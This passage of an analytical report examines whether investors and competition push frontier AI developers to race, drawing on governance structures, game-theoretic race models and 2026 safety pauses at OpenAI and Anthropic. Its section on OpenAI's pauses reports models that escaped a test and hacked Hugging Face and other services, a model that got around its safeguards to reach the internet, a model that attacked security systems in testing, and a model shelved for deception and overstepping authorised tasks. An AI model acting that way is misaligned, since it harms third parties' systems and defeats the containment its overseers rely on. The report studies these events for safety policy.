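| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | No |
| Google | The board, if Page and Brin agree | No |
| Meta | In practice only Zuckerberg | No |
| xAI | In practice only Musk | No |

Taken literally, Russell's statement that investors would fire a chief executive who stopped is therefore wrong for all five. It fits Microsoft and Amazon better. Both have one vote per share and no controlling founder, so their shareholders could replace the people who decide whether to keep funding OpenAI and Anthropic.

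A founder who controls a company can pursue any policy over shareholders' objections, even a reckless one. Shareholders who thought Musk or Zuckerberg was moving too fast would have no more power to slow them down than other shareholders would have to speed them up.

### The need for more money

A chief executive who cannot be outvoted still has to find buyers for the company's shares and debt. How much power this gives investors depends on how long the developer can operate without new funding. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion a year, earns $80 billion and has $60 billion in reserve. It can go three years without raising money. If it holds back a model and loses a quarter of its revenue, it earns $60 billion a year, and the reserve lasts only 18 months. Slowing down means it has to raise money sooner, with a weaker business to show investors.

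A developer with a lower share price also has to sell more of the company to pay for the same number of chips. Anthropic's founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes however much stock the company issued, but the existing owners, including employees, would own a smaller part of it.

Sam Altman's statements about a stock-market listing show that OpenAI needs investors' money but has some room to resist their demands. In October 2025 he called a listing "the most likely path" because of the company's capital needs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he thought it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety, and ruled out a listing that year. He defended OpenAI's complicated structure by saying the company must be able to make decisions that are not obviously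 in its shareholders' interest. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him saying that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop AI development.

The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to a New York Times report that Ma describes, OpenAI was already leaning in June towards postponing its listing, and a leading reason was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then quickly tumbled. The war with Iran had also unsettled markets, and OpenAI could afford to wait after its funding round in March. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but a chief executive who cared only about the share price could have made the same decision.

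Investors also had little to object to in that autumn's calls for a slowdown. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said he did not think investors would necessarily see the calls as a negative, because the companies were not saying they would stop training models or stop using more computing power. If Luria is right, investors were calm because they expected little to change.

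Anthropic is a better test, because it delayed pretraining its next model only weeks after selling shares to the public. Amodei kept his job, which the voting rules had made almost certain. But the company had just taken in more than $100 billion, and Lifland estimates that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A long delay at a company that needed money within the year would be a harder test.

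Investors may already influence what Anthropic tells them. Mowshowitz thinks the share-sale filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Before the filing appeared, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Any such discount did not stop the shares from selling above the estimated price range.

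### The sceptical case

*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, objects that people often assume, without showing how, that investors force AI developers to race. It accepts that companies that pursue profit tend to win in the long run, since the others go bankrupt or never get funded. But this happens on average and over many years. In the short run, investors often fail to stop a company from ruining itself, as with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. A developer might therefore be free to decide against training one dangerous model, even if it could not ignore its investors for a decade.

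Comparing companies gives the sceptics some support. If shareholders' votes drove the race, developers whose founders control the vote, such as Meta and xAI, should be slower than the rest. Neither has been known for holding back, so pressure from votes probably doesn't make them hurry. But Zuckerberg and Musk own enormous stakes and want to win, so they may do what impatient shareholders would have demanded anyway.

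One reader of the 2024 post thought informal power mattered more than formal power. In this view, OpenAI could not risk defying Microsoft in 2023, even where it had the legal right to, because every later investor would look at how it had treated Microsoft. In a law-review article on the governance of AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen instead connect the conflict at OpenAI to its formal structure, an unusual combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company. The two explanations are compatible, since the nonprofit gave the directors the authority to dismiss Altman, but the company's dependence on others made the decision impossible to sustain.

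Investors' informal power is hard to measure because a chief executive who expects them to object to a delay may never propose it, which leaves no dispute to record. Researchers could look for signs of this power in the timing of decisions. If developers released models unusually often in the months before they raised money, or shortened their safety tests then, that would suggest they were trying to please investors. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that developers raise money when they have a good model to show.

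Share prices are another measure, now that Anthropic is listed. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion announces a three-month delay for safety, and its shares fall 8% on a day when similar companies fall 3%. Investors have put the cost of the delay at about 5% of the company's value, or $50 billion. Researchers could compare that with the reaction to delays of the same length that had technical causes, to see whether investors object to caution or only to lost sales. To show that investors had any power over the decision, researchers would also need evidence that the developer shortened the delay after the price fell, without having learned anything new about the danger.

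Contracts and board records would be the most direct evidence of investors' power. Loan terms and funding milestones could show whether a delay triggers a penalty, and board minutes could show whether directors discussed investors' reactions before deciding. Most of this evidence is private, but some comes out in court cases. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. This is some evidence that investors could not overrule the committee, or did not try to. The public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays, and they may have been too short for investors to care.

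## Why competing developers go faster than they would choose together

A chief executive whom investors cannot dismiss still faces competition from other developers. Developers race when they go faster than they would if they could decide together. Since 2016, researchers have built mathematical models of such races. The developers in these models care about safety because they would lose whatever they own in a catastrophe, but under many conditions they race anyway. Real developers may therefore be racing even though they take the danger seriously.

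### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a transformative AI first. Much later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and decides how much of that speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less speed it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. An enmity of 0 means a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while an enmity of 1 means it considers losing as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar set-up and the same measure of enmity.

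Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Safety runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk), and each point of safety reduces speed by a point. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than 0.2, so its win would have at most a 20% chance of ending well. A win for the leader would have a 40% chance, but at an enmity of 0.5 that outcome is worth half as much to the follower. The two options are equally good for the follower, so 0.4 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. In general, that maximum is the lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1, 60% at 0.5, and zero at 0.2 or less.

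Enmity between developers need not be about money. A founder who thinks a rival would misuse powerful AI has a reason to hurry even without pressure from investors.

### Racing towards a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competitors affects a race to AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

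A developer that expects its rival to continue can be better off racing, even if both would be better off stopping. Suppose that winning is worth $1 trillion to a developer if the AI is safe, that a catastrophe would destroy $2 trillion the developer already has, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2, or minus $0.8 trillion. Losing is worth minus $1.2 trillion, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe and gets no prize. If everyone stopped, each developer would lose nothing. Dziuda gave this explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms affected by a catastrophe either way "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

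*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by modeling when firms choose to invest. It calls the conditions under which they rush into a losing investment the "suicide region", and finds that even the threat of extinction does not always stop them. The model assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, which makes finishing second unusually bad.

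In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more money always brings AGI sooner, but it does not always make AGI more dangerous. When there are few firms and reaching AGI is still worth something to them, extra resources can lower the risk because they leave room for safety work. A rule that slows every firm can also raise each firm's expected profit in the model, so an executive who is spending billions on the race might ask for regulation out of self-interest.

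### When a developer will accept a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the race comes from impatience, from the prize, and from the danger being shared among developers. Gan models several developers during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research throughout the period. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π, which represents commercial leadership.

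A month's delay gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous. The benefit is the reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period. (For small amounts, hazard is nearly the same as probability. A total hazard of 12% means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.) These are the other quantities, with the values that Gan uses:

- V is the hazard removed if every developer arrives a month later.
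- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. It measures impatience, or how much less a payoff is worth for each month it is delayed.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps in winning the prize, here 0.075 a month. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, Π ÷ (Π + N × B), here 0.5. It is not the number 3.14.

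Now suppose that three equal developers are racing and one considers arriving a month later.

1. Its own models cause one Nth of the danger, so its delay removes a hazard of V ÷ N.
2. Waiting costs it r, or 0.25% of its expected payoff.
3. Its chance of winning the prize, which was one in three, falls by κ × (1/N) × (N−1)/N, or about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize makes up half of what it expects to gain, this costs it κ(N−1)π ÷ N, or 2.5% of its expected payoff.
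4. It therefore waits only if V ÷ N is greater than r + κ(N−1)π ÷ N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition:

V > Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A developer will slow down only if a month's delay across the industry would reduce the hazard by more than 8.3 percentage points.

A common rule, one that binds every developer at once, changes both sides of this calculation. If all of them arrive a month later, none loses ground to the others, and the delay removes all of V. The only loss is r, so the developers should accept the delay if V is greater than 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the earlier threshold.

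For a developer with an expected payoff of $1 trillion, delaying by a month costs $27.5 billion: $2.5 billion from waiting and $25 billion from lower odds of winning. If V is 6%, the developer's delay removes 2 points of hazard, which is worth only $20 billion to it, so it carries on. The delay would also have been worth $20 billion to each of its two rivals, but the developer has no reason to count that. This is the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others. If all three waited, their odds of winning would not change, so each would gain $60 billion in safety and lose only $2.5 billion.

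### Impatience and the prize

Investors could raise this hurdle by being impatient or by placing a high value on winning. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Nr | κ(N−1)π | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Twice the impatience (r) | 1.5% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Twice the reward for arriving early (κ) | 0.75% | 15% | 15.8% |
| A prize worth a third as much | 0.75% | 3.75% | 4.5% |

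Impatience matters little in this model. Its baseline rate is 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. Even at 9% a year, the rate Anthropic pays on its notes to Broadcom, the hurdle would be only 9.8%. The rate would have to reach about 33% a year to have the same effect as doubling κ.

Investors still matter, because the size of the prize depends on what people expect commercial leadership to earn. If the developers valued the prize a third as much, they would cut research from 50% of their compute to about 8%, and the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to about 29. Investors' expectations can therefore affect how developers divide their compute as well as how much of it they can buy.

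Nobody has measured κ, and it could plausibly be high or low. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several advantages of being early. A product's users generate data that improves it, a good model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to change suppliers. But the paper also cites Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping. Anthropic released its first chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet by November 2026 Anthropic's valuation was higher than the one investors had given OpenAI in March. Being first with one product evidently did not decide the competition, though an early lead in AI that can do research might be harder to overcome.

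### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Gan finds that three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the shared rule that would be best for them. He also works out what would happen if the prize did not depend on speed, or if each developer took into account all the hazard created by its own research. The 37 months in the second row is calculated from his formula for arrival dates.

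| Does speed help win the prize? | Do developers ignore the danger to others? | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Yes | No | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No | Yes | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No | No (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private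 reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to safety.

The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 50% research share are all assumptions. The first two come from a worked example by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose κ so that racing developers would settle on a 50% share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers in that scenario to race this hard, not that real developers do.

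The results change considerably if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle falls to 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 44% of the gap, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would push developers past a 50% share even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, below that threshold. Gan argues that his model should use a higher figure than general estimates of AI risk, because in the model a full-speed takeoff is already under way.

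The 69-month figure also depends on investors funding rapid growth in compute while AI models barely improve. Under the common rule, developers nearly stop capability research and wait for safety research to catch up, but in the model their compute still doubles every six months, making it about 2,900 times as large by the end. It is hard to see who would pay for that unless customers wanted enormous amounts of the existing AI models. The developers' payoffs leave out revenue during the takeoff period, including any from customers who would pay more for a safer product. If funding stopped, the takeoff period would last even longer. A milder rule that could delay the end by at most 12 months would cut the research share to 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

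### More developers, or one that holds back

In Gan's main case, each developer races harder as more competitors join. The hurdle is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the research share rises from 11% to 50% to 95%, the most the model allows. This assumes that adding developers does not raise the total danger if research shares stay the same. If each newcomer does add danger, developers may slow down somewhat as the field grows, but the total danger still rises in every case he calculated.

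One developer acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is large for one company's decision, but it is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

If one developer slows down, its rivals might even speed up. A small slowdown improves the rivals' odds of winning, which may make each further gain in those odds matter more or less to them. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses, and speed up if it is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that competitors should slow down if a firm can make a credible commitment to caution. In both models, it matters whether the promise is credible, because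 a developer that could quietly break it would have a reason to do so.

In Gan's model, requiring developers to spend more on safety does not slow the race either. If they all had to raise safety's share of their compute from 5% to 25%, racing developers would raise research's share to 75% by using compute that would have served customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on research. For the same reason, Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 to reduce the danger without slowing developers.

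Developers in this model would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. None could then get ahead by hurrying. They would also all be working from the same frontier, so each would bear the full consequences of advancing it. The result shows how much the race depends on being able to keep a lead. In practice, developers publish late and keep their best methods private, and foreign rivals would also read any findings they published.

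### When rivals can watch each other

The developers in Gan's model choose a research share only once, so they cannot threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They find that if AI is dangerous enough, the firms can slow down without any agreement or government rule.

In their model, a firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1, while safety improves at a steady speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays level with safety or below it. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety, and the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

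| Danger of racing | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | The firms race |
| Between the two limits | They race, or they both pace |
| Above (1−g)α | They can pace, and racing regardless of the danger no longer makes sense |

If both firms race, each one's profits grow (1−g)(α−β) faster than if both pace. Below the lower limit, this extra growth outweighs the danger, so neither firm wants to pace. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1−g)α, because it falls behind. Above the upper limit, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing.

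When the danger is between the two limits, each firm does what it expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the danger is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns about 1.5% less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing from the start. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader prefers to pace too. The two firms could therefore keep racing even though both would rather stop, and changing their expectations might be enough to end the race.

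Patience also helps developers cooperate if the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, because a patient developer gives more weight to the greater danger later in the race. If the danger is constant, patience doesn't affect whether they can cooperate. Impatient investors could therefore do more harm here than in Gan's calculation, where doubling their impatience barely changed the hurdle.

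Cooperation also depends on how far capability is ahead of safety when the firms start. If the gap is already large, safety would take so long to catch up, and the firms would face so much danger in the meantime, that the leader prefers to keep racing. A slowdown that would have benefited everyone early on may therefore no longer do so later.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose a firm releases its models six months after building them, and its rival can't see them until then. If the rival paces at half speed, the firm can race in secret for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing works only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues found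 the opposite in their 2016 model, where teams that knew more about each other's capabilities created more danger. Those teams chose a level of safety once and could not respond to what they saw, so they could use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Frontier developers can respond to what they see, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The paper models two firms that cannot start again once they stop. Both stop if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out too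 slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps creating danger, so both may race until disaster strikes.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, however. When each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop, faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

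### Releasing too early or too late

Choi and colleagues model when two firms will release a product that might be unsafe, whereas the models so far are mostly about how fast developers build AI. Each firm can release the product now or test it first and release it later. Releasing now reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives.

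Suppose that a single seller of a safe product would make a profit of 1 per period, and that there is a 30% chance that the product is unsafe, in which case the firm must pay damages of 3. Suppose also that testing would catch every fault and that the firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe. The table gives a firm's expected profit over two periods.

| Share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Both release now | Release now, rival waits | Wait, rival releases now |
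|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Both firms always do better if both wait than if both release now. But when the first firm to release keeps 80% of the market, each does better by releasing now whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 0.25. At 70%, a firm rushes only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. At 60%, both wait. Whether the firms rush depends on the reward for being first, as it does in Gan's model.

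Competition can also make firms too slow. If testing misses many faults and the two firms' products are very similar, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's release than by testing its own product. Each firm then prefers that the other release first, so both may wait even though their combined profits would be higher if both released now. This might happen with a fault that a company could fix after a few complaints. The model applies much less well to a loss of control over AI, because it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm.

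### An experiment with a simple race

People may not behave as these models assume, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Depending on the group, a player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

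The results supported neither hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Players' scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

In the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but this evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead slightly raised the estimated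 odds of choosing it again.

Because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, some could be due to chance. The response to a rival's last move is the most convincing, since it appeared in every version of the analysis. It suggests that people respond to caution with caution, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, though developers answer to boards, staff and investors and these players did not. Players who chose Unsafe also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment left out the hazard externality. If their choices had endangered each other, players might have been more careful for fear of doing harm, or less careful because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway.

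## When developers slowed down for safety, and what it cost them

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work because of the harm their models could do. These decisions are a better test than a mathematical model or an experiment of the claim that investor expectations set the pace of AI progress. Both companies had customers to keep, investors to satisfy and rivals only a few months away.

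### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test and reached the open internet. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because it might have material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

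OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI held back some smaller experimental runs for longer. The company said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it gave no figure.

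A second worry concerned Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that played no part in the July hack. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It slowed the release, perhaps the first time a frontier developer had held back one of its own models over hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the dangerous ability in *Path to Astra* (2026) but judged the new safeguards good enough for release. Astra was out by 11 September. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, but the delay was at most about five weeks.

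OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The delay deserves only part of the credit, because OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to alignment research that began long before. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

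Three weeks after the large training run restarted, OpenAI had to stop again. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that an internal model had got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause was a few days shorter than August's but broader. It also stopped the most capable models from using tools, according to an AI-written summary of The Verge's report in SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026).

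During that pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, those tests showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so its customers probably waited only about a month longer for an upgrade.

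### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. In mid-August it argued in a 186-page report that it did not have to pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

By November, Anthropic had changed course. Amodei announced on the 30th that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and the company wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

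Other research continued, but with fewer people. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei also announced that the company would hold the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and would test a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capability research.

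Investors had read about a similar delay eleven days earlier. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the delay Amodei announced, because both accounts concern the pretraining of a new model and the security of its weights, six weeks is more than a month, and Amodei mentions only one such delay. But the prospectus describes the delay as having already happened, though a run due in November could hardly have been a month late by the 19th. It also gives theft as the reason, while Amodei adds alignment.

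Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the two delays are the same, but it seems much more likely that they are. In that case, investors learned little new about the delay itself from Amodei's essay. If the delays are different, Anthropic put off pretraining for more than ten weeks in total.

### Safety and other reasons to wait

A developer may have several reasons to delay a model, and even a company that cared only about profit would delay for some of them. One slowdown in the table, from the same months, had nothing to do with safety.

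| Slowdown | What it held up | Danger to others | Ordinary business reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August and September pauses | Training | Models hacking on their own | Liability for break-ins |
| Astra | Training and release | Cyberattacks, by users or by the model | Liability, reputation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | A model that deceives and oversteps | An unreliable product |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Training | Thieves using the model, poor alignment | Protecting a valuable asset |
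| Anthropic's hold on releases | Release | Misuse by customers | Liability, reputation |
| OpenAI's halt to new ChatGPT Pro sign-ups | Sales | None | Too little compute |

OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much compute, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A shortage like this can reduce the cost of a safety delay, because a company that already has more customers than it can serve loses few sales by releasing its next model a month late.

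Keeping staff is another business reason to slow down. Several of OpenAI's senior safety and ethics staff, including its head of safety systems, had left by August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Nobody can say how much each reason contributed, but the danger to others probably mattered more in the decision about Astra than in Anthropic's efforts to prevent theft. Anthropic would want to protect its most expensive product from theft even if the product were harmless.

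Some people suspected that the safety explanation was an excuse. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes internet users asking whether developers would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is some protection, but even employees could find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders could check by comparing the gap with earlier ones, or by asking evaluators inside the company when it had originally planned to start.

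Delays to training also take longer to reach customers than delays to release. Nolan's headline describes Anthropic as pausing the "release" of its next model, but Anthropic had not yet begun to train it, so customers would notice nothing for months. Altman likewise said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the training pause would affect later ones. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, customers lost an upgrade within weeks, but researchers could apply what they had learned from it to the next model.

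### How six weeks can shrink to three days

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its forecasting model to date the arrival of dangerous capabilities with and without Anthropic's six-week delay. Its median estimate of the difference was two to three days.

A developer can still make progress during six weeks without pretraining. Its researchers can improve existing models through reinforcement learning, test new methods and write better software, using the chips they had reserved for the new model. They can then apply what they learned when pretraining starts, so the new model may be better than if pretraining had started on time.

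Suppose the new model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster, and the company has to do without it for 42 days. It then loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. If the model would have made research 50% faster, the loss would be 21 days. Either loss would grow if every later model were also six weeks late. This calculation is an illustration, not the AI Futures Project's own method.

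The 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research has a larger effect than the pretraining delay, though it is only a third as long. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait applies to every new model, so the lost time adds up. It also keeps researchers from using their best tool, whereas the pretraining delay leaves them with all their existing tools.

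A developer that stops entirely can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and stops for a year, OpenAI reaches Anthropic's old position after two months and continues from there, so the most advanced AI in the world is two months behind where it would have been.

The changes that accompanied the pauses may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which checks models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, needs about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If all research needed this much monitoring, only 100 of every 120 units of compute would go to the research itself. In Gan's formula, where pace depends on the square root of research compute, progress would be about 9% slower, or roughly a month behind after a year. The actual slowdown is smaller because OpenAI doesn't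 have to monitor everything, but unlike a two-week pause, it continues indefinitely.

The same may be true of Anthropic's staff transfers. If the people who moved made up a tenth of its research labour, Tadepalli's formula implies that its methods would improve about 6% more slowly. Over a year, Anthropic would fall three weeks behind on methods, far more than the two or three days Lifland attributes to the pretraining delay. The tenth is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't said what share of its researchers moved.

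How much the delays improved safety is a separate question. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model very hard to steal, the delay could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in August, arguing that developers should take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety rather than wait for a fixed period.

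### Anthropic's share price

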